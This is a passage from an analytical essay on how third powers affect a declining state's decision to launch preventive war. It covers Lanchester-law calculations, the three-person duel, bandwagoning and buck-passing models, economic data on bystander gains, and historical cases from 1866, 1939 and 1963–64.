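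That last result is hard to believe as a rule for wars between great powers, where separate enemies are surely easier to handle than united ones. MacKay notes that the best-fitting values differ enormously from battle to battle, so the formula is of little use for predicting a particular battle. Still, the evidence from real battles gives no reason to think the square law is too pessimistic. If anything, 1.41 looks like a low estimate, and 2 would be safer for an attacker that expects heavy fighting.

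### Spoils, recovery and the length of the war

All these figures assume that B fights to the last unit and that nothing else changes. The next table relaxes one or two assumptions at a time but keeps the square law and the aim of ending level with C. B and C start with equal strength.

| Change to the example | Strength A needs, as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|
| None | 1.41 |
| A's spoils are worth a quarter of B's original strength | 1.25 |
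| A's spoils are worth half of B's original strength | 1.12 |
| Occupying B ties down forces worth a quarter of B's original strength | 1.60 |
| A makes good half of its losses before it faces C | 1.25 |
| A makes good half of its losses, but C grows by a fifth | 1.41 |
| B surrenders after losing a quarter of its force | 1.20 |
| B surrenders after losing half of its force | 1.32 |
| The war lasts four years and C grows by 3% a year | 1.51 |
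| The war lasts ten years and C grows by 3% a year | 1.68 |

Large spoils lower the required lead more than any other change in the table, and a ten-year war raises it most, with a costly occupation close behind. A conqueror that can use half of B's strength needs a lead of only 12%, but one that has to garrison a hostile country needs 60%. The disagreement between Liberman and Van Evera therefore matters a good deal to how much superiority is enough.

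These assumptions tend to change together. If B collapses quickly, A loses little, captures factories and weapons in good condition, and gives C no time to grow. A long war has the opposite effects and may also leave both sides in debt to the bystanders. In the example, an attacker that expects B to surrender after losing a quarter of its force, and takes spoils worth a quarter of B's original strength, needs only 1.00 times B's strength. If the war lasts four years and leaves A with an occupation that ties down as much again, A needs about 1.70 times B's strength. Leaders who are confident of a short war may therefore conclude that they need no superiority, and they will be badly wrong if the war is long.

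Recovery also makes third-party gain less lasting. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler found in the 1970s that after the major wars of the twentieth century, the countries that fought usually returned to their prewar path within about fifteen to twenty years. They called the rapid recovery of the losers the phoenix factor. A may therefore not need to care much about losing ground to C if it has nothing to fear from C for twenty years, but it can hardly count on recovering in time if C could attack within five. The phoenix factor can also hurt an attacker, because B may recover too, unless A has destroyed it as a state or keeps it occupied.

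In the model, fighting can also only reduce a state's strength. Wars destroy soldiers and weapons, but they also push governments to turn more of their economies into armed force. The Soviet Union had roughly twice as many people under arms in 1945 as in 1941, despite enormous losses. A bystander that has not mobilised may therefore have a smaller army than the victor when the war ends. Its gain is mostly in economic and potential power (the factories, money and people it has not used up), which takes time to turn into an army. The exhausted victor may have the larger army for a few years but be the weaker power after that.

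### Whether a bystander can use its gain

Third-party gain hurts A most if a bystander can exploit it, which may be easier when there are fewer great powers. With three, only A and C are left after the war, so C can attack a weakened A without worrying about anyone else. With five, C also has to consider D and E. If C has 100 units and attacks A when A is down to 50, then under the square law C wins with 87 units left, while D and E still have 100 each. C would lose ground to them, though much less than A lost to C, unless it gained 13 units in spoils.

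In a system of five great powers, if A is weakened by defeating B, it still has some protection because the bystanders C, D and E also have to fear one another's gains. This protection is limited, because C would lose less by attacking the weakened A than A lost against B, and C might offer D and E a share of what it takes.

C may also benefit from A's weakness without attacking. If A is weaker, its chances in a future war with C are worse, so by the logic of preventive war it must accept worse terms whenever the two have a dispute. This matters little to A if C wants nothing from it. Britain lost a great deal of ground to the United States during the First World War, much of it while the Americans were still neutral, but British leaders had little reason to fear an American attack. In Copeland's theory, declining states can never be sure of others' future aims, so they cannot count on a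 rival wanting nothing from them. The more confident a state is that its neighbours' intentions are peaceful, the less superiority it needs to make up for their gains.

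## What a third power can do: wait, resist the attacker or join it

In the calculations so far, bystanders either stayed out and kept their 100 units or joined the victim with a fixed probability. In reality, governments choose what to do, and a declining state has to guess their choices before it attacks. Copeland assumes that third powers will resist the attacker or stay out, both of which make a major war less attractive. But they can also join the attacker, or encourage a war they don't intend to fight in. A declining state may then need less superiority than it would without third powers.

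### Standing aside and egging on

Buck-passing means leaving another state to stop an aggressor. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), argues that threatened great powers usually prefer it to balancing. The buck-passer spares its own army and may gain power relative to the states that fight. Buck-passing is possible only in a multipolar system, because in a bipolar one there is no other great power to do the fighting. The state left to fight may collapse, however, as France did in 1940.

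Beliefs about military technology also affect the choice. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argue in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) that leaders who think attackers have the advantage, as in 1914, commit themselves firmly to their allies because the quick defeat of one could ruin them all. Leaders who think defenders have the advantage, as many did in the 1930s, expect the front-line state to hold and leave the fighting to it.

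Buck-passing removes Copeland's first reason for restraint but strengthens his second. By the earlier square-law figures, a declining state that expects every bystander to pass the buck needs only 1.41 times each rival's strength to defeat one of them without falling behind the others. With a smaller lead it can still win, but it will fall behind the bystanders.

Mearsheimer also describes two ways a bystander can encourage war. It can bait two rivals into fighting each other, as Russia tried to do after the French Revolution by urging Austria and Prussia to fight France so that Russia could act freely in central Europe. It can also prolong a war that has already begun by helping whichever side is losing.

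Baiting and prolonging serve the same interest but have opposite effects on a declining state's willingness to attack. A baiter has to make the likely losses from war look small, for example by promising neutrality. A state that expects a bystander to keep its enemy supplied should expect a long war, for which it needs a larger lead. Baiting seems to be rare, and Mearsheimer finds few cases. Leaders can usually see who would gain from their war, and the baiter also risks that one rival will win quickly and become much stronger.

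### The three-person duel

A well-known puzzle shows how much a weak third party can gain by doing nothing. Three people fight with pistols. The poor shot hits one time in three, the fair shot two times in three, and the perfect shot never misses. They take turns firing in that order until only one is alive. Each may aim at either opponent or miss on purpose.

The poor shot, who fires first, has no good target. If he kills the fair shot, the perfect shot kills him next. If he kills the perfect shot, he faces the fair shot, who now fires first. To see how that would go, let q be the poor shot's chance of winning against the fair shot when he himself fires first. He hits at once with probability 1/3. Otherwise he needs the fair shot to miss, which returns them to the start:

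q = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) × q, so q = 3/7.

When the fair shot fires first, the poor shot's chance is only 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7.

Suppose instead that he fires into the air. The fair shot will aim at the perfect shot, who would otherwise kill him. Two times in three he hits, and the poor shot then starts a duel that he wins with probability 3/7. One time in three the fair shot misses, the perfect shot kills him, and the poor shot gets a single try at the perfect shot. His chance of survival is

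(2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63, or about 40%.

The worst marksman has a 40% chance of surviving if he deliberately misses his first shot, compared with 31% if he aims at the perfect marksman and 26% if he aims at the fair one. Missing on purpose also gives him the best chance of the three, since the fair marksman then survives 38% of the time and the perfect marksman 22%.

The poor shot owes this partly to the order of fire. If the perfect shot goes first, he kills the fair shot and then survives with probability 2/3, which leaves the poor shot a 1/3 chance. The poor shot's weakness also helps him only because the other two aim at each other. With a hit rate of one half he would survive 57% of the time, but if he became more accurate than the fair shot, the perfect shot would aim at him first.

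The puzzle also assumes that the duel must go on until one person is left. Without that rule, the third person can keep the peace. If the perfect shot faced only the fair shot and had the first turn, he could kill the fair shot at no risk. With the poor shot present, doing so would give him a one in three chance of being killed. If all three would be content to survive together, and each trusts the others to hold their fire, nobody gains by shooting. This is close to Copeland's contrast between bipolar and multipolar systems. In Copeland's argument, however, the victor is in danger because the war has worn it down, whereas in the duel the danger is that the third person shoots next.

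### Rivals that keep fighting each other

*Lanchester model for three-way combat* (Kress, Caulkins and colleagues, 2018) adapts Lanchester's square law of attrition to three armies. Each army divides its fire between its two opponents in fixed shares, and the armies cannot form alliances. When one army is gone, the two survivors fight an ordinary two-sided battle.

Depending on the starting strengths, an army may win whatever the others do, or win only if it divides its fire well. Kress, Caulkins and colleagues also find a "king maker" range of starting strengths, where an army cannot win but decides which of the others does. In one example, armies A and B each aim 90% of their fire at the other. A wins if army C aims a third of its fire at A, but B wins if C aims two thirds of its fire at A.

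Their equations also give a simple rule for the strength that a third army needs. Suppose that two rivals are equally strong, that all three armies are equally effective, and that the third divides its fire evenly. If each rival aims a share h of its fire at the other, the third army wins when its strength is more than

2 × (1 − h)

times that of each rival.

| Share of fire that the rivals aim at each other | Strength the third army needs, as a multiple of each rival's |
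|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.2 |

If the rivals unite against the third army, it has to be stronger than the two combined, but an army a fifth the size of either can outlast both while they are absorbed in fighting each other. A declining state considering war with its rival should therefore worry even about third powers much weaker than itself if it expects the war to be so bitter that neither side can turn away from it.

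In the multilateral model of Kress, Lin and MacKay, the third party gets no such prize, because armies can redirect their fire at any time and only a dominant one survives. Two armies also gain little from a temporary alliance against the other, because the victim can divide its fire so that, when it is destroyed, its two enemies are evenly matched and on course to destroy each other.

The two models differ over what the armies can do, but the armies' aims also matter. In the multilateral model, each army wants to maximise its own survivors minus those of its enemies, so it would rather badly damage a likely winner than let it win. Kress, Lin and MacKay show that if each army tries only to reduce its own casualties, the weakest benefits again, because the two strongest fire at each other. A third party therefore gains most when the fighting powers care most about the enemy they are fighting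 and cannot easily stop. Great powers at war are often in that position, but unlike the armies in these models, they can make peace when they see a bystander pulling ahead.

### Joining the attacker

Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger or more threatening state instead of opposing it. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) argued that states often do it out of greed, whereas earlier theorists had mostly treated it as surrender by states too weak to do anything else. A state satisfied with what it has will balance to protect it, but a dissatisfied state may join the attacker for a share of the spoils. Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when the French army was already beaten.

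A partner changes both of Copeland's calculations because it fights on the attacker's side and takes some of the losses. Suppose again that the rival and the bystanders have 100 units each, and that one bystander joins the attacker. If the two share losses in proportion to their size, the square law implies that the attacker needs 1.13 times the strength of each of the others to win and still be level with the remaining bystanders, compared with 1.41 times if it fights alone. If the victors also gain spoils worth a quarter of the rival's strength and divide them in the same proportion, the attacker needs almost no lead. Two ordinary great powers can therefore win together the kind of war that Copeland expects only a superior power to attempt.

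A partner will want a share of the gains, however. In the earlier example, war was worth 60 to the declining state and waiting was worth 50. Suppose that a partner would raise the state's chance of winning from 70% to 90%, halve its costs of 10 and demand a fifth of the stake of 100. War would then be worth 0.9 × 80 − 5 = 67, only 7 more than fighting alone. An opposing third power would make war worth 50 less. A state that already expects to win can therefore lose much more from an extra enemy than it can gain from a partner.

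A weaker declining state gains far more from a partner. If its chance of winning is 40% today and will be 20% later, fighting alone is worth 30, the same as the best settlement it can expect if it waits. A partner that raised its chance to 80% on the same terms would make war worth 0.8 × 80 − 5 = 59. Such a state is unlikely to attack if it only hopes for help, but it might well attack if it has a firm agreement.

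Whether a third power should accept the offer is less clear, because its partner may be its next enemy. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, by Dylan Motin, uses an example that goes back to Schweller, in which three powers have strengths of 9, 6 and 3 and the victors divide the loser's strength roughly in proportion to their own. If the weakest joins the strongest, it ends with 5 to its partner's 13. If it joins the middle power, it ends with 6 to its partner's 12. This division leaves the ratio between the partners as it was, so a junior partner should prefer the weaker ally, which it will be better able to face afterwards.

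Powell (1999) formally modeled this choice in *In the Shadow of Power*. One state can attack either or both of two others. If it attacks only one, the other may wait, join the victim or join the attacker, knowing that the outcome will change its own position. Powell found that the third state usually waited or joined the attacker, and relatively rarely balanced by joining the victim. Its choice depended heavily on whether two armies fighting together are stronger than the sum of their separate strengths.

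In a rough example, whether a third state should wait or join a war depends on how strength affects the chance of winning. Suppose there are three equal states, winners take the losers' resources, partners divide them in proportion to their size, and the last two states fight for everything. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, a state that waits will face a victor twice its size and have a one in three chance of winning everything. If it joins either side, that side wins two times in three, and the partners then fight as equals, which again gives it a one in three chance. Since fighting causes losses, the state should wait. But if the chance of winning is proportional to the square of strength, waiting gives it a 20% chance and joining gives it 40%.

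The same arithmetic favours joining the victim when the attacker is stronger. With an attacker at 150 units and the others at 100, the third state's chance of ending up on top is 32% if it joins the victim, 27% if it joins the attacker and 14% if it waits. This seems to clash with Powell's finding, but the example assumes that the partners will eventually fight each other. A third state that expects to live in peace beside the attacker will care more about being on the winning side. In this example, it wins 86% of the time if it joins the attacker and 64% if it joins the victim.

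Both calculations leave out what the declining state can do to influence the third power's choice. It can offer a larger share or exploit the third power's quarrel with the rival, but it cannot easily convince the third power that it will keep its promises once the rival is gone. This is the commitment problem again, now between allies. It gets worse as the attacker gets stronger, so a markedly superior attacker needs partners less but also has more trouble finding them.

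### When no settlement satisfies everyone

Third powers can also make war more likely by making peace harder to arrange. Two states can always find a settlement that both prefer to war, unless the commitment problem or a misjudgement of strength prevents it. Gallop (2016) argues that three or more states cannot always do so, because their demands may be too far apart for any agreement to dissuade all of them from fighting.

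Suppose, for example, that three equal states share something worth 90, and that any two can take the whole of it from the third at a cost of c to each of the two. Peace is safe only if every pair already holds at least 90 − 2c. Adding up the three pairs counts every state's share twice, so

2 × 90 ≥ 3 × (90 − 2c), or c ≥ 15.

If each attacker would lose less than 15 (a sixth of the stake) by fighting, then however the stake is divided, some pair would do better to fight. But the two must trust each other to share the winnings, and they may not.

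Other assumptions give a more peaceful result. In Krainin's *Multilateral War Bargaining* (2014), three states bargain once, with full knowledge of each other's strength, and always avoid war. A strong ally makes a threat more credible but demands a larger share. Some stable arrangement always exists, and the threat of war still determines who allies with whom.

Peace is much less secure once power changes over time. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman 2016) models any number of countries that bargain repeatedly while their military strength varies, partly by chance and partly with how much they consume. If the countries are patient enough, war becomes inevitable and quickly spreads from one pair to the rest. Patience probably has this effect because a country suffers the losses from a war once but benefits permanently from removing a rival. In the rule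 for preventive war given earlier, patience increases the value of the stake without changing the losses from war.

Krainin and Wiseman find that when countries are less patient, peace is easier to sustain if they are equally strong or if something preserves existing inequalities. The second condition fits Copeland's view that a lead is dangerous when it is about to disappear. Contrary to both Copeland and Waltz, Krainin and Wiseman also find that changing the number of countries has no consistent effect. An additional power can rescue a victim, but it can also join the attack or become the next rival to be feared, and a general model gives no reason to expect one role to outweigh the others.

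The contrast between these models suggests that the number of powers matters less than Copeland's argument implies, unless something determines what the additional powers will do. Copeland gets his result by assuming that states are cautious and fear every neighbour. Such states have good reason to resist a conqueror, and few would trust one enough to join it.

### The record of three-power systems

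Some theorists have thought that three equal great powers should be especially safe. If one were about to absorb another, the third would have to rescue the victim or face an enemy twice its size, and knowing this, nobody would attack. Motin argues the opposite, because any two that stop worrying about each other can crush the third, which has no other great power to turn to.

His three cases are the eastern Mediterranean after Alexander the Great (281–202 BCE), the Three Kingdoms in China (214–264 CE) and the later Northern and Southern Dynasties (535–577). He counts central wars, which he defines as intense conflicts that include most of the great powers and may threaten the survival of at least one. This category is slightly broader than Copeland's major war. He finds nine in 174 years, or one every 19 years. In earlier work based on Levy's data, he found one every 39 years in multipolar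 systems and every 35 in bipolar ones. The multipolar rate would produce four or five in 174 years.

The second-ranked power began seven of the nine wars, the strongest began two and the weakest none. This fits poorly with Copeland's expectation that the initiator in a multipolar system will have marked superiority. Motin suggests that the strongest power holds back for fear of driving the others together. The second can attack with more confidence, because the weakest is unlikely to side with the strongest, which might go on to dominate them all. The weakest also benefits when the attack pushes back the most dangerous power. On this account, the second-ranked power needs less of an advantage to attack when there is a third power.

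Third powers took every one of these roles in the wars. In China, Wu declared allegiance to Wei, the strongest state, in 217 so that it could act against Shu. When Shu attacked Wei two years later, Wu seized Shu's eastern territories. After Shu's counterattack failed, Wu dropped its allegiance to Wei and was soon fighting it. By the end of the 220s Wu was conducting combined operations with Shu. When Wei invaded Shu in 263, Wu tried to distract Wei with attacks elsewhere. These failed, and Wu rushed to seize what it could of Shu before Wei did. Wu survived alone until 280.

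Northern Zhou's conquest of Northern Qi in 576–577 shows how an attacker can try to win over a third power. Zhou expanded its army from about 50,000 men in the 550s to 170,000 by 575, and it released prisoners to improve its relations with Chen, the third power. Chen did not help Qi but tried to seize some of its land, and Zhou pushed it back. Within a few years the Sui dynasty, which had taken over Zhou's enlarged state, conquered Chen too. Fear of decline cannot explain Zhou's attack, since Zhou was rising and Qi was weakening. A third power's passivity can apparently encourage ambitious states as well as those that fear decline.

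In each of the three systems, the weakness of one power set off a race for its resources. Usually the others competed, but late in 203 BCE Macedon and the Seleucid Empire secretly agreed to divide Egypt's possessions while Egypt was in revolt. Neither could risk letting the other take them all. So a great power may attack a rival mainly to stop a third from profiting first. This reverses Copeland's logic, because a power then loses ground by staying out.

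The comparison of war rates is weaker evidence than it looks. Fighting during the Three Kingdoms was so continuous that Motin admits one could count it as a single war. In each of the three cases, the rulers also claimed the same inheritance, either Alexander's empire or a united China, and would probably have fought often whatever the number of great powers. Motin compares these cases with systems from other periods, so he cannot separate the effect of having three powers from the effect of time and place. The repeated scramble over a failing power is better evidence, because it appears in cases with so little else in common.

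### When third powers restrain, and when they do not

A third power does most to restrain a declining state from attacking when it is strong enough to change the result, is near enough to arrive in time, and expects to be the next target. The attacker must also be able to see all three in advance. A power that intends to stay out can restrain the attacker too, if it can later use what it gains from the war and the attacker has reason to fear this.

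The declining state's decision depends just as much on what the third power would do if there were no war now. The earlier limit of one in five on the risk of an opposing coalition assumed that waiting is worth 50. If the declining state expects the third power to side with the rising state in a later dispute, so that waiting is worth only 30, it should attack even at a coalition risk of up to three in five. If it expects the third power to protect it, so that waiting is worth 58, even a risk of one in twenty is too high. The third power can therefore prevent a preventive war by protecting the declining state as well as by threatening to oppose it, and can make war more likely by moving closer to the rising state.

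Some third powers do not affect the choice. They may be too weak or too far away to act before the war is over, or they may have no dispute with the attacker that its losses would make worse. Third powers also do not affect the choice if the declining state is strong enough to beat all the others together, or if its decline is too slight to justify any war.

Third powers encourage war when they offer the attacker help or reliable neutrality, or when they look ready to seize the rival's resources themselves. The effect is strongest on states that lack marked superiority and could not win alone. For these states, a pact with a third power can substitute for a military lead, so a declining state's diplomacy may be a better warning of war than the size of its army.

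## Who gained from past wars, and which leaders allowed for it

The calculations so far assume that a bystander loses nothing while others fight. Real bystanders lose customers, suppliers and sometimes ships, though a few grow rich. A bystander gains in absolute terms if the war leaves it richer or stronger than peace would have. Third-party gain is relative, so a state that grows poorer can still make a third-party gain if the states at war lose more.

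### Output at war and next door

In *The Price of War* (2026), Federle, Meier and colleagues combined records of wars since 1870 with economic data for 60 countries, which produce about nine-tenths of the world's output. They used more than 1,700 battles to locate each war between states. They call a country a war site if there was fighting on its own core territory, a belligerent if it took part only abroad, and a third country if it stayed out. They then estimated how far output moved from its prewar trend after a war began, allowing for how bloody the war was.

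In an average war, which kills, wounds or captures soldiers equal to 2% of the war site's population, output there falls almost 10% below trend within about four years. It is still 5% below after eight years and takes about twelve to recover. Output also falls in third countries that traded heavily with the war site, by 2% if their imports from it had been worth 3% of their GDP. Third countries that had little trade with the war site and don't border it seem largely unaffected.

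Both kinds of bystander gain relative to the war site. If the war site loses 10%, a bystander that loses 2% still becomes about 9% larger relative to it (0.98 ÷ 0.90), and an unaffected bystander about 11% larger. Almost all of this gain comes from the war site's losses, not from bystanders growing faster.

The result for belligerents fits Copeland's argument less well. Their output stays on trend on average, so bystanders don't gain on them, and bystanders that traded heavily with the war site fall behind them. An attacker that keeps the fighting on its rival's soil may therefore avoid much of the loss that Copeland expects. Federle and colleagues think that military spending, which rises by as much as 2.5% of GDP, offsets the damage belligerents would otherwise suffer. But output includes the shells and tanks that a war uses up, and it leaves out dead soldiers and debt. Their group of belligerents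 also includes states that played small parts in distant wars, such as most members of the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991. The average probably understates the losses a great power would suffer in an all-out war, even if it fought only abroad.

Over the first four years of a war, war sites and belligerents added nearly 1% of their populations to their armed forces, while the armed forces of third countries did not change significantly in size. This fits the earlier point that bystanders gain mostly in economic and potential power.

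How much distant countries gain is uncertain. Federle, Meier and colleagues (2024) found in an earlier version of their study that output in neighbouring countries fell by more than 10% over five years, while output in very distant countries could rise. The 2026 version attributes the losses mainly to trade and reports no clear gain for distant countries. A great power on another continent can usually expect to avoid the losses, but it should not count on a war making it richer.

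Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor had already found in *Collateral Damage* (2010), using data on trade between pairs of countries since 1870, that war greatly reduced trade. Trade between enemies fell most, but neutrals also traded less with countries at war, and the effects lasted for years. For the two world wars, Glick and Taylor estimated that the cost of lost trade might be of the same order of magnitude as direct costs such as lost lives. Neutrals can still trade with each other, so a neutral usually loses less than a belligerent cut off from half its markets.

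A projection based on past wars, reported in a release on the German science news service idw, found that the war in Ukraine would cost third countries more output in total than Ukraine, but far less relative to the size of their economies. Ukraine would lose about $120 billion by 2026, or about 60% of its 2021 output of roughly $200 billion. Third countries together would lose about $250 billion, including $70 billion for the European Union, which is roughly a quarter of 1% of one year's world output. A few third countries gained outright. Norway, which shares a border with Russia, sold gas at much higher prices, and its finance ministry put the extra revenue for 2022 and 2023 at more than €100 billion.

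### The United States and Japan in the First World War

The First World War is the usual example of a war in which bystanders gained. American exports to Britain, France and their allies rose from about $0.8 billion in 1914 to $3.2 billion in 1916. Before the war, Americans owed foreigners about $3.7 billion more than foreigners owed them. By 1919 that private balance had reversed, and Allied governments owed the US government roughly another $10 billion. Japan's exports more than tripled in value between 1914 and 1918, partly because prices rose. Its firms took over Asian markets that European exporters could no longer supply, and the country went from debtor to creditor.

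Neither the United States nor Japan was purely a bystander in the First World War. The United States joined in April 1917. Japan entered in August 1914 and seized German possessions in China and the Pacific, but did little fighting after that. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates allow a rough comparison of output.

| Country | Part in the war | Change in output, 1913–1918 |
|---|---|---|
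| Japan | At war from 1914, little fighting | +28% |
| United States | Neutral until April 1917 | +15% |
| Britain | At war from 1914, fighting abroad | +13% |
| Germany | At war from 1914, mostly abroad, under blockade | −18% |
| France | At war from 1914, much of it on French soil | −36% |

On these figures, the American economy grew by 80% relative to the French economy, 40% relative to the German and only 2% relative to the British. The American economy had been growing at nearly 4% a year before the war, which would have added about 20% over five years, so the United States probably did not grow faster than it would have in peace, whereas Japan did.

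Britain's output follows the pattern that Federle and colleagues found for belligerents, but its finances do not. Britain sold many of its foreign investments and ended the war owing the US government about $4 billion. Comparing output alone would miss most of Britain's decline relative to the United States. Germany also fought mainly on other countries' territory, but its output fell, so fighting abroad does not protect an attacker that can be blockaded.

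Small neutrals close to the fighting did much worse than the United States. Norway stayed out of the First World War but lost about half its merchant fleet, mostly to German submarines and mines. The states that gained most were far away, had goods the belligerents needed, and could ship them safely.

### Third countries in the trade war of 2018–19

A trade war shows what bystanders gain when two rivals stop buying from each other but no factories are destroyed. The United States and China raised tariffs on about $450 billion of annual trade in 2018 and 2019. *Global Reallocations in the US-China Trade War* (Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average American tariff on the affected goods rose from about 4% to 25%. The tariffs covered trade equal to 3.6% of American GDP and 5.5% of Chinese GDP.

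*The US-China Trade War and Global Reallocations* (Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) examines how the tariffs affected other countries by comparing products that the United States and China had taxed with products they had not. The data cover 5,203 product categories and most of the world's large exporters, excluding those that mainly sell oil. If taxed and untaxed products in the same sector would otherwise have grown alike, any difference in their growth is the effect of the tariffs.

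Third countries' exports of taxed products grew on average 6.4% more than their exports of untaxed ones. A 25% American tariff on a Chinese product is estimated to have raised their sales of it to the United States by about 7%. Their sales to China barely changed. Surprisingly, they also sold more to the rest of the world. One explanation is that producing more for American buyers lowered their costs, which made them more competitive everywhere.

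Countries' results varied widely around the average. Exports of taxed products grew by 14.6% relative to untaxed ones in Thailand, 9.1% in Mexico and 1.2% in Canada, and fell by 11.3% in Ukraine. The margins of error are wide, and of these four only Thailand's figure is clearly different from zero. Fajgelbaum and colleagues attribute the differences partly to whether a country's goods replace Chinese and American ones or are used together with them. Thailand's goods replaced them, while Ukraine's seem to have been used together with them, so Ukraine sold less when China and the United States traded less.

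About three quarters of the variation in gains came from how countries responded, and little of it from what they had exported before the tariffs. A government could not have predicted its gain just by checking whether it already made the taxed goods. Openness seems to have helped, as NBER's *How the US-China Trade War Affected the Rest of the World*, a summary of an earlier draft from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports larger gains for countries with strong trade agreements and more foreign investment. It also reports that total world trade rose by 3%.

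These gains were absolute, unlike most of those in shooting wars, but they shifted relative power only slightly. Growth in taxed exports relative to untaxed ones does not measure the growth of a country's total exports, let alone its income. Some of the gain went back to China. Caroline Freund and colleagues found in 2023 that the countries that replaced Chinese suppliers in the American market tended to be closely tied to Chinese supply chains.

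The next round of the trade war was harder on third countries. In April 2025 the US government announced tariffs of 46% on Vietnam and 36% on Thailand, two of the countries that had gained most in 2018–19. It later settled on about 20% for both and threatened higher rates on Chinese goods shipped through Vietnam. American tariffs on China briefly reached 145%. According to Chinese customs figures, China's exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, but its total exports rose by more than 5% as Chinese firms sold more in Southeast Asia, Africa and Europe. Third countries therefore faced both American tariffs and stronger Chinese competition at home, and keeping their earlier gains depended on the decisions of both rivals.

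### Copeland's tally

If Copeland's condition is right, the states that started major wars should have met it. He counts six such wars in multipolar systems between 1600 and 1945: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, the Seven Years' War, the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. In five of them, the state that started the war had marked military superiority. Germany started two of these five, in 1914 and 1939, and both times its plan to beat the other great powers one after another failed.

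The exception is the Seven Years' War. Frederick II of Prussia invaded Saxony in August 1756, when his kingdom had only about four million people and Austria, Russia and France were drawing together against him. Austria wanted to recover Silesia, which Frederick had seized in 1740, and had been preparing a war of its own. Neither Prussia nor Austria had marked superiority, whichever one blames for the war. Austria had allies instead, which fits the earlier point that partners can substitute for a military lead. Frederick expected an attack the next year in any case, so he had little choice except over timing. Prussia survived with the help of British money, and because a new tsar took Russia out of the war in 1762.

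The tally of five out of six leaves out the years in which a superior state started no war. If some state had marked superiority half of the time, and superiority made no difference to when wars began, there would still be about an 11% chance that at least five of the six wars fell in such periods. If superiority was present only a third of the time, the chance drops to about 2%. The strength of the tally as evidence therefore depends on how often one state had a clear lead over the rest, which a list of wars cannot show.

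The tally also cannot show why leaders acted as they did. A strong state might start wars because it is confident of beating its rival, without considering third powers. Better evidence comes from cases in which leaders discussed third powers or planned for their own state to be one.

### Napoleon III in 1866

In 1866 the French emperor Napoleon III tried to profit from a war between Prussia and Austria. Most observers expected a long struggle that Austria might well win. Napoleon hoped the two would exhaust each other so that he could mediate and gain influence in Germany, and perhaps territory near the Rhine.

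Napoleon III encouraged Italy's alliance with Prussia in April 1866, which gave Prussia the confidence to fight and forced Austria to defend two fronts. On 12 June he signed a secret agreement with Austria in which he promised neutrality. In return, Austria promised to give up Venetia whether it won or lost, and Napoleon meant to pass the territory on to Italy. He had something to gain from either outcome, and both sides had reason to believe that France would stay out. This was close to what Mearsheimer calls baiting.

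The fighting began within days, and on 3 July Prussia broke the main Austrian army at Königgrätz. Napoleon's foreign minister urged him to send troops to the Rhine while most of the Prussian army was still in Bohemia. Napoleon agreed, then changed his mind. He was ill, part of his army was in Mexico, and he doubted that the rest was ready. When he asked for compensation in August, including land on the left bank of the Rhine, Prussia refused. By then it had absorbed several north German states and grown from about 19 million people to 24 million. In 1870 it led the German armies that defeated France and ended Napoleon's reign.

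Napoleon III was right about who gains from a long war, but he had no plan for a short one. A bystander that waits for two rivals to wear each other down needs troops ready in case one of them wins quickly. However, troops on the frontier might have made Prussia hesitate to start the war he hoped to profit from.

Bismarck, the Prussian minister president, thought about third powers more carefully. In 1866 Prussia left the Rhineland almost undefended, gambling on French neutrality that he could not expect to last long. After Königgrätz, his king wanted to march on Vienna and take Austrian land. Bismarck insisted on a quick peace that cost Austria no territory except Venetia, largely because he feared that France would intervene if the war went on. Copeland's condition does not cover this war, which two great powers fought for limited aims, but it is one of the clearest cases of a leader ending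 a war early because of what a third power might gain from it.

### Stalin in September 1939

Stalin also hoped that others would exhaust each other. On 7 September 1939, six days after Germany invaded Poland, he told Georgi Dimitrov, the head of the Communist International, that he saw nothing wrong in the two capitalist camps "having a good hard fight and weakening each other", according to Dimitrov's diary. He said the Soviet Union could set one side against the other. Its pact with Germany was helping Germany for now, he said, and next time the Soviet Union would urge on the other side.

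The diary is much better evidence than the text of a speech that Stalin supposedly gave to the Politburo on 19 August, before the pact, setting out the same plan. A French news agency published that text in November 1939, and many historians doubt that it is genuine. But the diary does not prove that a long war in the West was Stalin's main purpose. He may have wanted above all to stay out of a war his army was not ready for and to take the territory in eastern Europe that the pact promised him.

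Stalin gained at first. By the summer of 1940 the Soviet Union had taken eastern Poland, the Baltic states and part of Romania, with few losses except in its war with Finland. But his plan depended on France holding out. When France fell, according to Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs, Stalin cursed the French and British for letting Hitler beat them so fast. A year later Germany attacked the Soviet Union, using some captured French vehicles, and about 27 million Soviet people died in the war.

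Napoleon and Stalin each expected a long war in which the attacker's losses would exceed its spoils. Instead, the attacker won more than it lost and emerged with larger resources and an experienced army. Their mistakes should still not reassure a declining state, because it worries about what bystanders will do with their gains, and both men clearly meant to use any gains they made.

### Asking the other power first

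Two governments that considered attacking a rising nuclear power first tried to settle how a third power would respond. In July 1963 President Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. He told Harriman to find out how the Soviet leader Khrushchev saw China's nuclear programme, and whether he would act against it or accept American action. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the episode from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

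Khrushchev was not interested in working with the United States against China's nuclear program, and he played down the danger. He probably could not have agreed without confirming Chinese charges that he was siding with capitalists against a communist ally. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked, unilateral American attack but were willing to explore joint action with Moscow. When Johnson's national security adviser raised the subject, the Soviet ambassador seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

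Washington had good reasons to ask first. The Soviet Union still had a defence treaty with China, and an American attack might have driven the two back together just as their alliance was collapsing. An opposing coalition was a greater worry than third-party gain, since a few air strikes would hardly have weakened the United States. State Department officials also doubted the benefits, arguing that a small Chinese arsenal would change little and that China could rebuild what it lost.

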